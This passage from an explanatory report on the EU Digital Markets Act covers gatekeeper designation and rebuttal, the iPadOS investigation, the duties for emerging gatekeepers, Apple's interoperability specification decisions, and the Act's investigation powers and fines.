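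In October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court on how to decide the case, recommended dismissing the parts of the appeal he was asked to examine. Schrepel (2026) sets out his reasoning in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard, which he takes to require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". But he would also give companies a firmer right to an investigation. Although Article 3(5) says the Commission "may" open one when a company meets the standard, he thinks it must do so before rejecting the company's arguments. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

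Schrepel criticizes how far this departs from ordinary competition law. Under Article 102, the authority must prove its case, and the company can bring new evidence to the General Court. Under the Digital Markets Act, the company must prove its case and produce its evidence at the start. Schrepel accepts that the legislators designed the Act this way and that Biondi did not misread it.

One good reason for the difference is that designation is not a finding of wrongdoing and carries no fine, so it arguably needs less proof than an infringement does. Another is that the company knows far more than the Commission about who uses its service and how. If it could hold evidence back for court, the Commission would have to designate companies without seeing their best arguments. ByteDance was not taken by surprise either. It had met Commission officials at least four times before notifying in July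 2023, although it then had only a week to answer their preliminary views.

ByteDance told the Commission that complying would be expensive and would make it harder for TikTok to enter new markets. The Commission disregarded this because it did not relate to the thresholds, and the General Court agreed. The duties don't allow this defence either, so a challenger has almost no opportunity, before or after designation, to argue that the rules will make a market less competitive. This seems a more serious problem than the standard of proof, since most of ByteDance's arguments had too little support to succeed even under a somewhat lower standard.

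### How much discretion the Commission has

Critics can also make the opposite objection, that the Commission accepts rebuttals too readily and on grounds it has never fully stated. Article 3(5) mentions two responses to a rebuttal, which are to reject it or to open an investigation. Yet seven of the services in the table avoided designation without either. The Commission has allowed this when it considered that a company's arguments "clearly and comprehensively" showed that a service did not meet the criteria. ByteDance pointed out this practice to the General Court, which did not need to decide whether it was lawful.

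The practice is easy to defend in a clear case, because an investigation would waste five months, but it leaves competitors little opportunity to object. Even when there is an investigation, they have no right to take part unless the Commission asks for their views, as the Opera case showed.

The Commission has also never said how small a service must be to rebut the presumption. Edge was small enough at about 6% of browser activity, but TikTok was too large at half the size of Facebook, which leaves a wide gap between the two. The outcome also depends heavily on what a service is compared with. Edge had a small share of browsing across all devices but a substantial one on Windows computers, and Opera wanted the Commission to look at computers separately. The court refused because the Act lists "web browsers" as one category, whatever device they run on.

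The late figure for TikTok, a share of 5% to 10%, illustrates the same difficulty. Edge's 5.8% is a share of web pages viewed, while TikTok's figure is a share of users added up across platforms, so someone who spends two hours a day on TikTok and a minute on Pinterest counts equally for both. A company can make a heavily used service look small by choosing the second kind of measure. Without published guidance, companies cannot be sure which kind the Commission will accept.

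Courts limit this freedom somewhat by requiring the Commission to investigate diligently and impartially, and not to rely only on what the company sends it. But the judges in Opera's case held that the Commission did not have to go through the factors, such as network effects and lock-in, that the Act prescribes for designating a company below the thresholds. A company will raise whichever of those factors favour it, so the Commission has to look for the others itself.

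Some competitors can sue when the Commission decides not to designate a service, as Opera did over Edge. The court allowed Opera's case to proceed because the decision affected Opera individually. The two browsers had similar levels of use, and a choice screen in Edge could have brought Opera many new users. A small developer who hoped for fairer terms from a platform would find it much harder to show an individual effect.

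## Designation below the thresholds and ahead of entrenchment

Rebuttal is for services that meet the thresholds without being important gateways. The thresholds can also miss a service that businesses depend on if it falls short of one of the figures. *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act* (Bostoen and Monti, 2025) treats rebuttal as the correction for false positives and Article 3(8) as the one for false negatives.

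Article 3(8) covers any company that provides a core platform service and meets all three criteria in Article 3(1) but misses at least one threshold. The Commission "shall" designate such a company, so in principle it has no choice once it has established that the company meets the criteria. However, it needs a market investigation first, and under Article 17(1) it "may" open one but is not required to. If the Commission had other priorities, a company could therefore hold a gatekeeper's position for years without being designated.

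### What the Commission has to prove

No presumption applies below the thresholds, so the Commission bears the burden of proving each of the three criteria. *Clouded Judgment* (2026), a brief by the US think tank International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), opposes designating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and argues that the Commission cannot simply reuse evidence for one criterion to prove another. For example, a high turnover may show that a company matters to the European economy, but it does not show that businesses need the service to reach their customers.

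Article 3(8) lists seven factors and tells the Commission to consider "some or all" of them, as far as they are relevant. The Commission still does not have to define a market or prove dominance. The European Union did not specify what would prove each factor, so the right-hand column below is partly inferred from the wording and the Commission's first case.

| Factor | Evidence that would bear on it |
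|---|---|
| Size, operations and position | Turnover, market value, and how the service compares with its rivals |
| Business users and end users | User counts, how close they are to the thresholds, and whether they are rising |
| Network effects and data advantages | Signs that customers attract businesses and businesses attract customers; data that rivals cannot obtain |
| Scale and scope | Costs that rise little as users join, or that the company can spread over several products, including outside the EU |
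| Lock-in | The cost of switching, how many users also use a rival, and habits or default settings that keep people where they are |
| Conglomerate structure or vertical integration | Profits or data from one business that support another |
| Other structural characteristics | Any other lasting feature of the business or service |

The Commission must also consider foreseeable changes in these factors, including planned mergers. If a marketplace with 40 million users had agreed to buy one with 15 million, the Commission would have to consider the effect of the purchase as well as the current figure.

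If a company seriously fails to comply with the investigation, for example by withholding evidence, and continues to do so after a warning, the Commission may designate it on the facts available.

### Twelve months, if all goes well

The Commission adopts a decision that opens the investigation and states its purpose. Under the Act, it "shall endeavour" to send the company preliminary findings within six months and to finish within twelve, so both periods are only targets. Twelve months is about twice as long as it allows itself for investigating a rebuttal. In its investigations of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, it took just over seven months to reach preliminary findings.

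The company can reply to those findings before the Commission decides. A committee of national representatives also gives a non-binding opinion on the draft decision.

### The iPad's operating system

The Commission has completed this procedure once, for iPadOS, which runs Apple's tablets. When Apple notified its services on 3 July 2023, it accepted that iPadOS was an operating system covered by the Act but said that the system fell below the user thresholds. The Commission at first planned to designate it anyway under the ordinary presumption, along with iOS, the iPhone's operating system, and told Apple so in a letter of 25 July.

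By September the Commission had accepted that iOS and iPadOS were separate services. According to Bostoen and Monti, Apple had submitted a table of 30 functions available on only one of them. The Commission listed iOS on 5 September and opened an investigation into iPadOS the same day.

Apple met the financial test. Its EU turnover was well above €7.5 billion in each year from 2020 to 2022, and its average market value in 2022 was above €75 billion, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 29 kwietnia 2024 r* (2024), the Polish version of the decision's official summary. iPadOS had about 110,000 business users, eleven times the threshold, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission designates Apple's iPadOS as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act*. But it had fewer than 45 million monthly end users. The Commission kept the exact number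 confidential but described it as close to the threshold and likely to rise. Because of this shortfall alone, iPadOS also failed the three-year test.

The European Commission's *Case DMA.100047* (2023), the decision that opened the investigation, relied mostly on general features of Apple's business. For example, people could start an email on one Apple device and finish it on another, which made other companies' tablets less attractive. Apple could also spread the cost of developing iPadOS over all the devices it sold. These points would apply to almost any Apple product and provide little evidence about whether other businesses depend on the iPad.

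The investigation produced better evidence, much of it from app developers. Bostoen and Monti report that one in three developers earned 80% of their tablet revenue through the iPad, and that iPad users spent 2.5 times as much on in-app purchases as Android users. The iPad was especially important to makers of games, note-taking apps and word processors. Each tablet system needs different software, and most of the developers who responded to the Commission offered their apps on at most two systems.

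This last finding helped explain why other tablets failed to catch up. Developers who could afford to support only two systems chose the most profitable ones, and buyers then preferred the tablets with the most apps. Android and iPadOS each had 1 to 1.5 million apps, while Amazon's Fire tablets, the nearest rival, had fewer than a million. Microsoft and Amazon both entered the market but could not attract enough apps to compete on a large scale.

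For the third criterion, the Commission noted that iPadOS had been one of the two leading tablet systems in the EU for more than ten years. It also expected user numbers to keep growing, but did not need that forecast to show that Apple was already entrenched.

The Commission sent Apple its preliminary findings on 13 December 2023, received Apple's reply on 17 January, and added iPadOS to Apple's designation on 29 April 2024. The investigation took less than eight months. Apple then had to meet all the duties that apply to an operating system. The European Commission's *Apple's operating system iPadOS must comply with all relevant obligations* (2024) mentions a free choice of default browser, alternative app stores, and access to iPadOS features for other companies' headphones and smart pens.

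There was strong evidence that developers depended on the iPad, which shows why a user count alone can mislead. The Commission designated iPadOS, which had fewer than 45 million users, because only one other tablet system was comparable. It did not designate Microsoft's Edge browser, which had more than 45 million, because Edge was small compared with Chrome. In both cases, the Commission gave more weight to a service's position among its rivals than to its number of users.

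The Commission needed an investigation, however, because of how it had drawn the boundary between services. It treated Android on phones and tablets as a single service, as Alphabet had proposed, partly because developers follow much the same process for both. It treated Apple's phone and tablet systems as separate services, a difference Bostoen and Monti find curious. If it had treated them as one, the iPad would have been covered from the start. Instead, Apple's duties for the iPad began almost eight months after those for the iPhone.

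The case is a limited precedent for designating companies further from the thresholds, because Apple was already a gatekeeper and iPadOS narrowly missed one threshold and was closely connected to services already designated. ICLE accepts the decision as filling a gap but objects to extending the method to services that miss both user thresholds. It warns that the Commission could end up replacing the published thresholds with lower, undisclosed ones. It also argues that companies have a stronger claim to equal treatment under Article 3(8), because the Commission chooses whom to investigate.

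### A shorter list of duties for emerging gatekeepers

The third criterion in Article 3(1) also covers a company that will foreseeably have an entrenched position "in the near future". If the Commission designates a company on that ground under Article 3(8), Article 17(4) allows the Commission to apply "only one or more" of nine duties to the company.

| Article | What an emerging gatekeeper may have to do |
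|---|---|
| 5(3) | Let businesses offer the same products elsewhere at different prices or on different terms |
| 5(4) | Let businesses promote offers to customers and make contracts with them outside the platform, free of charge |
| 5(5) | Let people use content or subscriptions in a business's app even if they bought them elsewhere |
| 5(6) | Leave users free to complain to public authorities and courts |
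| 6(4) | Let people install other companies' apps and app stores on its operating system |
| 6(7) | Give other companies free access to the operating system and device features that its own products use |
| 6(9) | Let end users transfer their data, with continuous and real-time access |
| 6(10) | Give businesses free access to the data that they and their customers generate on the platform |
| 6(13) | Keep its conditions for ending a service proportionate and easy to use |

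Most of these duties make it easier for users to switch to a competitor or use one alongside the gatekeeper. The list omits many of the rules that restrict how a gatekeeper uses its advantages. An emerging gatekeeper could still rank its own products first, use its business customers' private data to compete with them, and combine personal data across its services without the consent that the Act requires of other gatekeepers. Other EU laws, such as those on data protection, would still apply.

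The Commission may impose only those duties on the list that are appropriate and necessary to stop the company from entrenching itself "by unfair means", so it must connect each duty to a way the company might unfairly keep out rivals or trap users. For example, if a young marketplace's contracts forbade sellers to offer lower prices elsewhere, that could justify the duty in Article 5(3), but attracting sellers by charging them less would not by itself justify any duty.

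The short list covers only duties from Articles 5 and 6. Article 17(4) does not exempt an emerging gatekeeper from the other provisions that apply to every gatekeeper, including the requirement to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions. That requirement could be useful, since buying a competitor is one way to become entrenched.

A company does not move automatically from the short list of duties to the full one, so if it became entrenched, it might keep its lighter duties until the Commission next reviewed its designation.

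### An unused power

The Commission had not used Article 17(4) by the summer of 2026. That follows because the power is available only after a designation under Article 3(8). ICLE counts only one, iPadOS, where the Commission found Apple's position already entrenched. The pending cloud cases also rely on a current position rather than a forecast. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) says that Amazon and Microsoft "appear to hold" an entrenched position.

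One likely reason is that few companies qualify. The Commission can forecast only the third criterion, so an emerging gatekeeper must already have a significant impact on the internal market and provide an important gateway. A promising start-up would not qualify. The Commission also has to investigate for about a year to impose only a few duties, and the company may soon meet the thresholds and owe them all anyway.

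The power could bring forward the first duties of Larkfield, the invented furniture marketplace, by fourteen months. Larkfield first had more than 45 million users in 2028, but under the ordinary presumption its duties would not begin until November 2031. If the Commission opened an investigation in March 2029 and met its twelve-month target, the first duties could begin in September 2030. But Larkfield was still below both financial thresholds in 2028, so the Commission would have to prove Larkfield's impact on the internal market as well as predict its entrenchment.

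### Whether to act on a forecast

Fourteen months can matter in a market with strong network effects. Once most users and businesses have settled on one or two platforms, a better product may not be enough to draw them away, as Microsoft and Amazon found with tablets. Rules that keep customers free to move are more useful before that happens. They may also cost less to comply with, because a company can design for data transfers from the start instead of rebuilding an established product.

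The main objection is that a growing company may be the best hope of challenging an existing gatekeeper. Bostoen and Monti warn that designation could hold such a company back by adding compliance costs and limiting how it uses data to develop new products. Today's largest platforms grew without those limits. Microsoft made a related argument that if Bing were designated, it would have to offer Edge users a choice of search engines, and most of the benefit would go to Google. The Commission refused to consider the argument because it did not concern the criteria for designation.

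The short list answers part of this objection. It omits the choice-screen rule that worried Microsoft and the main restrictions on using data. It does include duties to open an operating system to other companies' apps and devices, which could be expensive for a small challenger. The Commission could leave those duties out, and it would have good reason to, because if a forecast proves wrong, it can easily lift a ban on restrictive contracts, but the company cannot recover the engineering work it has already done.

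Forecasts are also hard to prove. ICLE argues that the Commission would have to explain how a company will become entrenched, say roughly when, and support both claims with evidence available at the time. It bases this on the Marketplace judgment, although the court there did not rule on predictions. Still, the Commission has to give adequate reasons for any designation, so a general claim that a fast-growing service will become unassailable would probably fail. No court has had a designation of this kind to review, so it remains unclear how likely entrenchment must be and how near the "near future" is.

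Part of the difficulty is timing. Early in a company's growth, the Commission would have little evidence that the company's position will last. A few years later it would have much better evidence, but the company might already be entrenched, in which case the short list of obligations would no longer apply.

Article 17(4) also excludes some of the companies it would suit best. It applies only to designations under Article 3(8), so the Commission cannot offer the shorter list of duties to a company that meets all the thresholds, even if it was recently a challenger. ByteDance, which called TikTok a challenger to Meta and Alphabet, therefore had to rebut the presumption completely or accept the full set of duties.

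## The obligations and how they are made more specific

The Act contains 22 numbered obligations: nine in Article 5, twelve in Article 6, and one in Article 7 about messaging services.

### What the duties prevent

Most of the duties fall into six groups:

| What the duties prevent | Main provisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining personal data without consent | 5(2) | Microsoft and Alphabet now ask users whether they agree to have their data combined across services |
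| Tying one service to another | 5(7), 5(8) | Alphabet no longer requires a Gmail address from people who open a Google account |
| Self-preferencing | 6(2), 6(5) | Amazon may not rank its own-brand products above similar ones from other sellers because they are its own |
| Blocking steering to cheaper offers | 5(3), 5(4), 5(5) | A developer can tell iPhone users that a subscription costs less on its website |
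| Refusing interoperability | 6(4), 6(7), 7 | A watchmaker can use the iPhone features that Apple's own watch uses |
| Refusing access to data | 5(9), 5(10), 6(8) to 6(11) | A Google user can make one request and then receive new data every day, week or month |

If a user refuses to let a gatekeeper combine data, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year. The European Commission also requires gatekeepers to offer a less personalised but equivalent version of the service to users who refuse.

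Article 5(8) prohibits a gatekeeper from making people sign up for one large service to use another. It applies even to a service not listed in the designation decision, such as Gmail, if that service has enough users to meet the thresholds. Alphabet dropped its Gmail requirement after long discussions with the Commission.

Gatekeepers also have a few duties outside the six groups. They must let users uninstall apps and change default settings, and may not stop anyone from reporting them to a public authority. They must also give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to their app stores, search engines and social networks.

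A gatekeeper could technically follow all these rules and still discourage people from using the rights they provide, for example by hiding a choice in a confusing menu. Article 13 therefore prohibits any conduct that undermines compliance, including through interface design. A gatekeeper also may not make a service worse for people who exercise those rights.

### From general wording to detailed instructions

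The duties in Article 5 apply as written, and the Commission can issue a specification decision about them only in proceedings it opened because it suspected circumvention. Their wording can still be disputed. Article 5(4) requires gatekeepers to let developers promote outside offers "free of charge", yet the Commission accepts that an app store may charge for first bringing a developer a new customer. In March 2025 it took the preliminary view that Alphabet's fees were too high and lasted too long. The Commission had no milder formal procedure for settling the right fee, so it and Alphabet have had to argue about it in a case that could end in a fine.

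Under Article 8, the Commission can specify the measures a gatekeeper must take to comply with Articles 6 and 7. It can open specification proceedings on its own initiative or at the gatekeeper's request, though it may refuse such a request. It must send the gatekeeper its preliminary findings within three months of opening the proceedings, and publish a summary so that others can comment. It must adopt its decision within six months of opening the proceedings. The measures must be effective, and proportionate to the circumstances of that gatekeeper and service. If they do not work, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

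A specification decision is legally binding, but it involves no finding of a breach and no fine. The Commission can still pursue the same company for non-compliance. By April 2026 it had opened four specification proceedings, two about Apple and two about Google.

The messaging duty in Article 7 grows in dated stages. It applies only to Meta, for WhatsApp and Messenger:

| Deadline for Meta | What other messaging services can ask to exchange with WhatsApp and Messenger |
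|---|---|
| March 2024 | Text, images, voice messages, videos and files between two people |
| September 2025 | The same in group chats |
| September 2027 | Voice and video calls, including with groups |

Another messaging service must request each connection, and Meta then has three months to make it work. Meta must preserve the level of security it gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. Users of either service can choose not to connect. The Commission can extend the deadlines if Meta shows it needs more time to keep messages secure. Two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, announced in November 2025 that they would connect to WhatsApp.

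The messaging interoperability duty is the only one that automatically becomes more demanding after a company becomes a gatekeeper. The dates depend on when the Commission designated Meta, not on whether WhatsApp grows. Legislators staggered the duty by technical difficulty, since encrypted group calls between different apps are harder to build than text messages between two people.

The Commission also had to consider extending Article 7 to social networks. In its first review, it decided that it was too early to do so. A study it had commissioned found that connecting social networks would be more complex than connecting messaging apps, and that few users or businesses wanted it.

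### The orders to Apple

The Commission adopted the first two specification decisions on 19 March 2025. Both concern Apple's duty under Article 6(7) to give other companies free access to the features that its own products use. One covers devices that connect to an iPhone, such as watches, headphones and televisions. The other covers how Apple handles requests for access to further features of iPhones and iPads.

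The Commission chose connected devices partly because many of the requests Apple had received were about them, according to its *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025). Users like how smoothly Apple's devices work together, but this integration makes it harder for them to switch to another company's watch or headphones. The Commission opened the proceedings on 19 September 2024, sent Apple its preliminary findings in December, received 63 public comments and adopted the decision on 19 March 2025.

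The decision covers nine features. The deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*.

| iPhone feature | What Apple had kept for its own products | Deadline for opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Showing images and replying from a watch | Test version without some functions by the end of 2025; everything by 1 June 2026 |
| Background activity | Guaranteed updates to a watch while its app is not on screen | Partly by the end of 2025, fully by the end of 2026 |
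| Audio switching | Headphones that move automatically from a computer to an incoming call | 1 June 2026, with one function due by 1 June 2027 |
| Direct Wi-Fi connection | Fast transfers between two devices without a network | With iOS 26, then an update for the next version of the Wi-Fi standard |
| Nearby file transfer | The full functions of AirDrop, Apple's file-sharing service | Partly by 1 June 2026, fully by the end of 2026 |
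| Media casting | The full functions of AirPlay, which sends video and sound to a television | End of 2026 |
| Short-range payments link (NFC) | Passing card details to a ring or bracelet | End of 2025 |
| Pairing | Setting up a new device by holding it near the phone | Test version by the end of 2025; for users by 1 June 2026 |
| Automatic Wi-Fi | Joining networks whose passwords the phone has saved | End of 2025, with further network information by 1 June 2026 |

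For all nine features, access must be free, work as well as it does for Apple's own products, and require no extra steps from the user. When Apple adds a function to one of these features for its own products, it must also make the function available to other companies. The order therefore covers new functions without a further decision by the Commission.

The decision on requests sets deadlines for each step. Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible and 40 to present a plan. It then has six, twelve or eighteen months to develop the solution, depending on its complexity, and must release it within 24 months. If Apple refuses, the developer can appeal to an internal review board and then ask for an independent conciliator, whose costs Apple pays if the developer is a small or medium-sized company. Apple must also keep developers' confidential information away from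 the teams that build its own competing products.

Most of these procedural rules took effect in May 2025, and the conciliation scheme followed in July. Apple publishes a tracker of the requests that developers have agreed to make public. It has been introducing the nine features gradually. By 15 December 2025, developers could test pairing and improved notifications in a trial version of iOS 26.3. In May 2026 the European Commission described Apple as still introducing the measures with successive iOS updates. Several of the largest changes, including media casting and full file transfer, are not due until the end of December 2026.

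### Apple's objections and court cases

Apple called the decisions "bad for our products and bad for our European users" (MacRumors, *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'*, 2025). At a court hearing in October 2025, it said the Act imposed "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens" (MacRumors, *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court*, 2025).

Apple's privacy concern is clearest with automatic Wi-Fi. A list of saved networks can reveal where someone lives, works and travels, and Apple must now share it with other companies' devices. The Commission responds that Apple may apply the same user controls and permissions as it does for its own devices. This protects people who understand what they are agreeing to, but it does not let Apple demand more from a company it trusts less. Article 6(7) does allow strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the "integrity"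 of the operating system and its features, but unlike the exception in the messaging duty, it does not separately mention users' privacy.

Apple's other objection is commercial. Daring Fireball's *EU Adopts New ‘Interoperability’ Requirements for Apple Under DMA* (2025), a commentary on the decisions, complains that the EU now sees itself as entitled to decide how iOS works. It argues that the Act outlaws Apple's main competitive advantage, which is making devices that work together better than other companies' do. This is somewhat overstated, because Apple may integrate its products as closely as it likes if it gives others the same access. But the obligation does reduce the reward for inventing a new connection between devices. Because the Act requires only equal access, Apple could also comply by withholding a new feature from everyone in the EU, which would hurt users without helping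 competitors.

The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone may use and modify, thinks the Commission asked for too little. FSFE (2025) criticised the decision on requests for its long deadlines and weak requirements for technical documentation. A small developer facing a two-year wait may run out of money before Apple releases the solution.

Apple has challenged both decisions in the General Court. MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) reports that Apple accuses the Commission of exceeding its powers and breaching the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Apple also disputes the technical measures on Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing. MLex's *Software industry group can intervene in Apple’s EU antitrust challenge* (2026) reports that both cases were pending in May 2026, when the court allowed FSFE to support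 the Commission in one of them.

These cases became more important in July 2026, when the General Court held that a company can contest Article 6(7) itself by challenging a specification decision, without first being found in breach. Apple had already argued in its designation case that the duty interferes disproportionately with fundamental rights, especially its right to property. If Apple succeeds on that point, the ruling would weaken the Act well beyond nine iPhone features, because the same duty applies to Android and Windows.

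FSFE's main reply to the property argument, set out in its *Legal Corner* (2026), is that independent developers and device owners also contribute to the value of Apple's products. That is a good reason to give them some access, but it does not settle how much engineering work Apple must do for them free of charge. The court will probably have to examine proportionality more closely than this argument does.

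### Reports, audits and notice of acquisitions

Each gatekeeper must send the Commission a detailed compliance report within six months of designation, publish a summary, and update both at least once a year. The Commission has held public workshops where developers and consumer groups could question the companies about their measures.

Article 15 requires each gatekeeper to submit a separate, independently audited description of how it profiles consumers. Profiling means using personal data to analyse or predict things such as a person's interests and behaviour. The Commission passes the description to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, who can use it to enforce data protection law. The gatekeeper must also publish an overview but may leave out business secrets. All seven gatekeepers submitted updated descriptions in 2025. Article 15 does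 not itself restrict profiling, so its effect depends on what regulators do with the information.

Gatekeepers also reported three planned acquisitions to the Commission in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Many of the most recent involved AI. The Commission cannot block a deal under this reporting duty, but it shares the information with national authorities, which can refer a deal to the Commission under the EU's merger rules if they have jurisdiction over it.

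This notice requirement may miss some important deals. In an "acqui-hire", a large company recruits a start-up's key staff, sometimes without buying its shares or assets. The Commission examines case by case whether such a hire counts as an acquisition under merger law. Gatekeepers have reported several such deals, but a company that thinks a hiring agreement falls outside the definition has little reason to report it.

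### Two narrow exemptions

Under Article 9, the Commission can suspend an obligation if compliance would endanger the economic viability of the gatekeeper's EU operations. Lower profits or expensive engineering work would not be enough. The danger must come from exceptional circumstances beyond the company's control, and the suspension may go no further than necessary to remove it.

Under Article 10, the Commission can exempt a company from a duty on grounds of public health or public security, at the company's request or on its own initiative. It must review exemptions and suspensions at least once a year, and can provisionally suspend a duty in an emergency.

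Neither provision helps a gatekeeper that believes a duty makes its product worse. The gatekeeper can ask the Commission for a specification decision on how to comply, but this procedure cannot remove the duty.

### Updating the duties without a new law

A specification decision binds one company. To change a duty for every gatekeeper, the Commission can use a delegated act under Article 12, but only after a market investigation has found a practice that the existing duties do not deal with effectively. The practice must limit contestability or be unfair in the same way as those the Act already covers. It might, for example, create lasting barriers to entry or deny competitors the same access to a key input as the gatekeeper has.

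The European Union limited what such an act may do:

| The Commission can use a delegated act to | It needs new legislation to |
|---|---|
| Extend a duty from some core platform services to others on the list of ten | Add an eleventh kind of service |
| Extend a duty to other users or other types of data | Create an entirely new duty |
| Specify how gatekeepers must perform a duty, including one in Article 5 | Remove a duty from Article 5 or 6 |
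| Add or remove functions in the messaging duty | Change the thresholds for turnover, market value or users |

The duty to offer businesses fair access terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission could use a delegated act to extend it to video-sharing platforms, which are already on the Act's list of core platform services. It could not use a delegated act to ban gatekeepers from buying start-ups, because the Act only requires them to report such purchases.

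The procedure is also slow, and an update could easily take two years. The Commission has up to 18 months to publish the results of its investigation, and Parliament and the Council then have at least two months to object to a draft. The Commission opened its first such investigation, into cloud computing, only in November 2025.

These limits have a democratic purpose. The duties can cost companies billions of euros, so elected legislators should decide which ones exist. However, the Commission can adapt existing duties only to new practices that resemble the old ones. If a new kind of service raises a different problem, the Commission has to propose a law and wait for Parliament and the Council to agree on it. The original Act took almost two years from proposal to entry into force.

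### Whether one list is too blunt

Many of the duties came from earlier competition cases, as the law firm Taylor Wessing points out. The ban on self-preferencing, for example, closely follows the Google Shopping case. Each case examined one company's conduct in one market, so critics object to applying the resulting rule to every gatekeeper. A practice that harmed competition in one case may be harmless, or even useful, when a different company adopts it.

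The same obligation can also impose very different burdens on different companies. Article 6(7) requires much more of Apple, which designs its phones, watches and software to work together, than of a company that already licenses its operating system to many manufacturers. Under the United Kingdom's more tailored approach, set out in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024), the competition authority designates a company and then writes conduct requirements for it.

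In its review of the Act, the European Commission concluded that achieving the same results through individual competition cases would have cost more and taken much longer than using a common list of obligations. Some gatekeepers also change their services without any formal case. The comparison with competition law is fair, but it leaves out the more relevant alternative of a law that applies in advance and sets different duties for each company. The Commission was also assessing a law that it had proposed and now enforces.

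A common list probably saves time. The Commission does not have to negotiate separate duties with each company, and companies cannot use designation proceedings to argue for lighter ones. As Apple found, they also cannot attack a duty in court by challenging their designation. If the Commission had chosen Apple's duties individually, Apple could have challenged each choice from the start.

How much time the common list saves depends on the duty. A ban on a contract term can take effect as soon as the company changes the contract. Interoperability takes engineering work, and a general rule does not specify what to build. Article 6(7) began to apply to the iPhone in March 2024, and the Commission specified the nine features for connected devices a year later. The last function is due in June 2027, more than three years after the obligation began to apply.

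The Apple decisions also show that the Act is less uniform than its critics suggest, because the Commission can tailor a general duty to one company. This works reasonably well for interoperability, where the main disagreement is about how to provide access. It is less helpful when a company objects to the duty itself, and it is normally unavailable for Article 5. Tailoring also takes officials a lot of time. The Commission needed six months of technical discussions to specify nine features of one operating system, and it would need separate proceedings to give Google or Microsoft equally detailed instructions.

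## Investigations, fines and structural remedies

When the Commission suspects a breach, it can go beyond specifying a duty and use its powers under Articles 20 to 31, which range from requesting information to imposing fines. Article 18 adds remedies against gatekeepers that repeatedly break the rules.

### Gathering evidence

The Commission can investigate before it formally opens a case. It can ask a company for information or demand it by a binding decision, require access to data, algorithms and test results, and interview anyone who agrees. It can also inspect a company's offices, where officials may copy records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain how a system works. If the company resists, the member state concerned must help the officials, with police if necessary.

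A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. For Alphabet, the maximum would be about €3.6 billion, nearly eight times the largest fine it has received for breaking one of the Act's main duties.

Every gatekeeper must also appoint compliance officers who are independent of its operating business. Their head reports directly to the company's management body and cannot be dismissed without its approval. These officers are still employees, so the Commission also depends heavily on outsiders. Rivals and users can send complaints to the Commission, but it does not have to act on them.

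### From the opening of a case to a decision

The Commission begins a case by adopting a decision to open proceedings. It later sends the company preliminary findings, which explain the suspected breach and the measures that could end it. The company may consult the Commission's file, except for confidential material, and has at least 14 days to reply.

The Commission must "endeavour" to adopt a non-compliance decision within twelve months, but this target is not binding. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, so a gatekeeper can't just wait for a slow case to expire. Each formal investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, and time spent in court does not count.

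The Commission can order interim measures if delay could cause users serious and irreparable damage. It must already have opened proceedings, but it needs only a prima facie case, meaning evidence that points to a breach before full examination. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that many respondents to the Commission's 2025 consultation wanted it to use interim measures and higher fines. The Commission did seek interim measures against Meta over a WhatsApp policy that excluded rival chatbots, but it used ordinary competition law rather than the DMA.

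The Act (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) lets the Commission make a gatekeeper's commitments binding only during an Article 18 investigation into systematic non-compliance, which comes late in the process. In an ordinary case, the company can change its conduct and the Commission can close the file without any binding commitment.

In April 2025, the European Commission closed a case against Apple about browser choice and default settings without finding a breach. Apple had improved the screen on which iPhone users choose a browser, made other defaults easier to change, and let people uninstall Safari and the App Store. If Apple reversed these changes, the Commission would have to open a new case and prove that Apple had broken the underlying duty.

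When the Commission finds a breach, it must order the company to stop within a set period and to explain how it will comply. It may also fine the company if the breach was intentional or negligent.

### How large the penalties can be

The ceilings depend on a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Alphabet's was about €356.5 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, which gives these limits:

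| Penalty | Ceiling | Maximum for Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for a procedural breach, such as withholding information | 1% of annual turnover | €3.6 billion |
| Fine for breaking a duty | 10% of annual turnover | €35.7 billion |
| Fine for a repeated breach | 20% of annual turnover | €71.3 billion |
| Periodic penalty payment | 5% of average daily turnover, for each day | €49 million a day |

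The 20% ceiling applies only when the repeated breach concerns the same service. Google could face the higher limit if it again favoured its own services in Google Search, but the limit would still be 10% if it did so on YouTube, which is listed as a separate service.

Periodic payments are meant to make a company obey an order, not to punish it for past conduct. The Commission's press release on the Google fines gives the ceiling as 5% of total worldwide turnover, which is misleading because Alphabet would reach that sum only by paying the daily maximum every day for a year. The payments don't begin automatically when a deadline passes, because the Commission must first adopt a further decision.

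In setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company had done it before. The Act doesn't require the fine to exceed what the company earned from the breach.

### The first fines: Apple and Meta

On 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the duties took effect, the Commission opened five cases: two against Apple, two against Alphabet and one against Meta. It issued its first two decisions on 23 April 2025, fining Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

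Apple's case concerned the steering duty in Article 5(4). The Commission examined three sets of Apple's terms, including special terms for music streaming apps. It found that all of them restricted developers too much and that Apple had not shown the restrictions were necessary and proportionate. It ordered Apple to remove the restrictions and not to replace them with anything that had the same effect.

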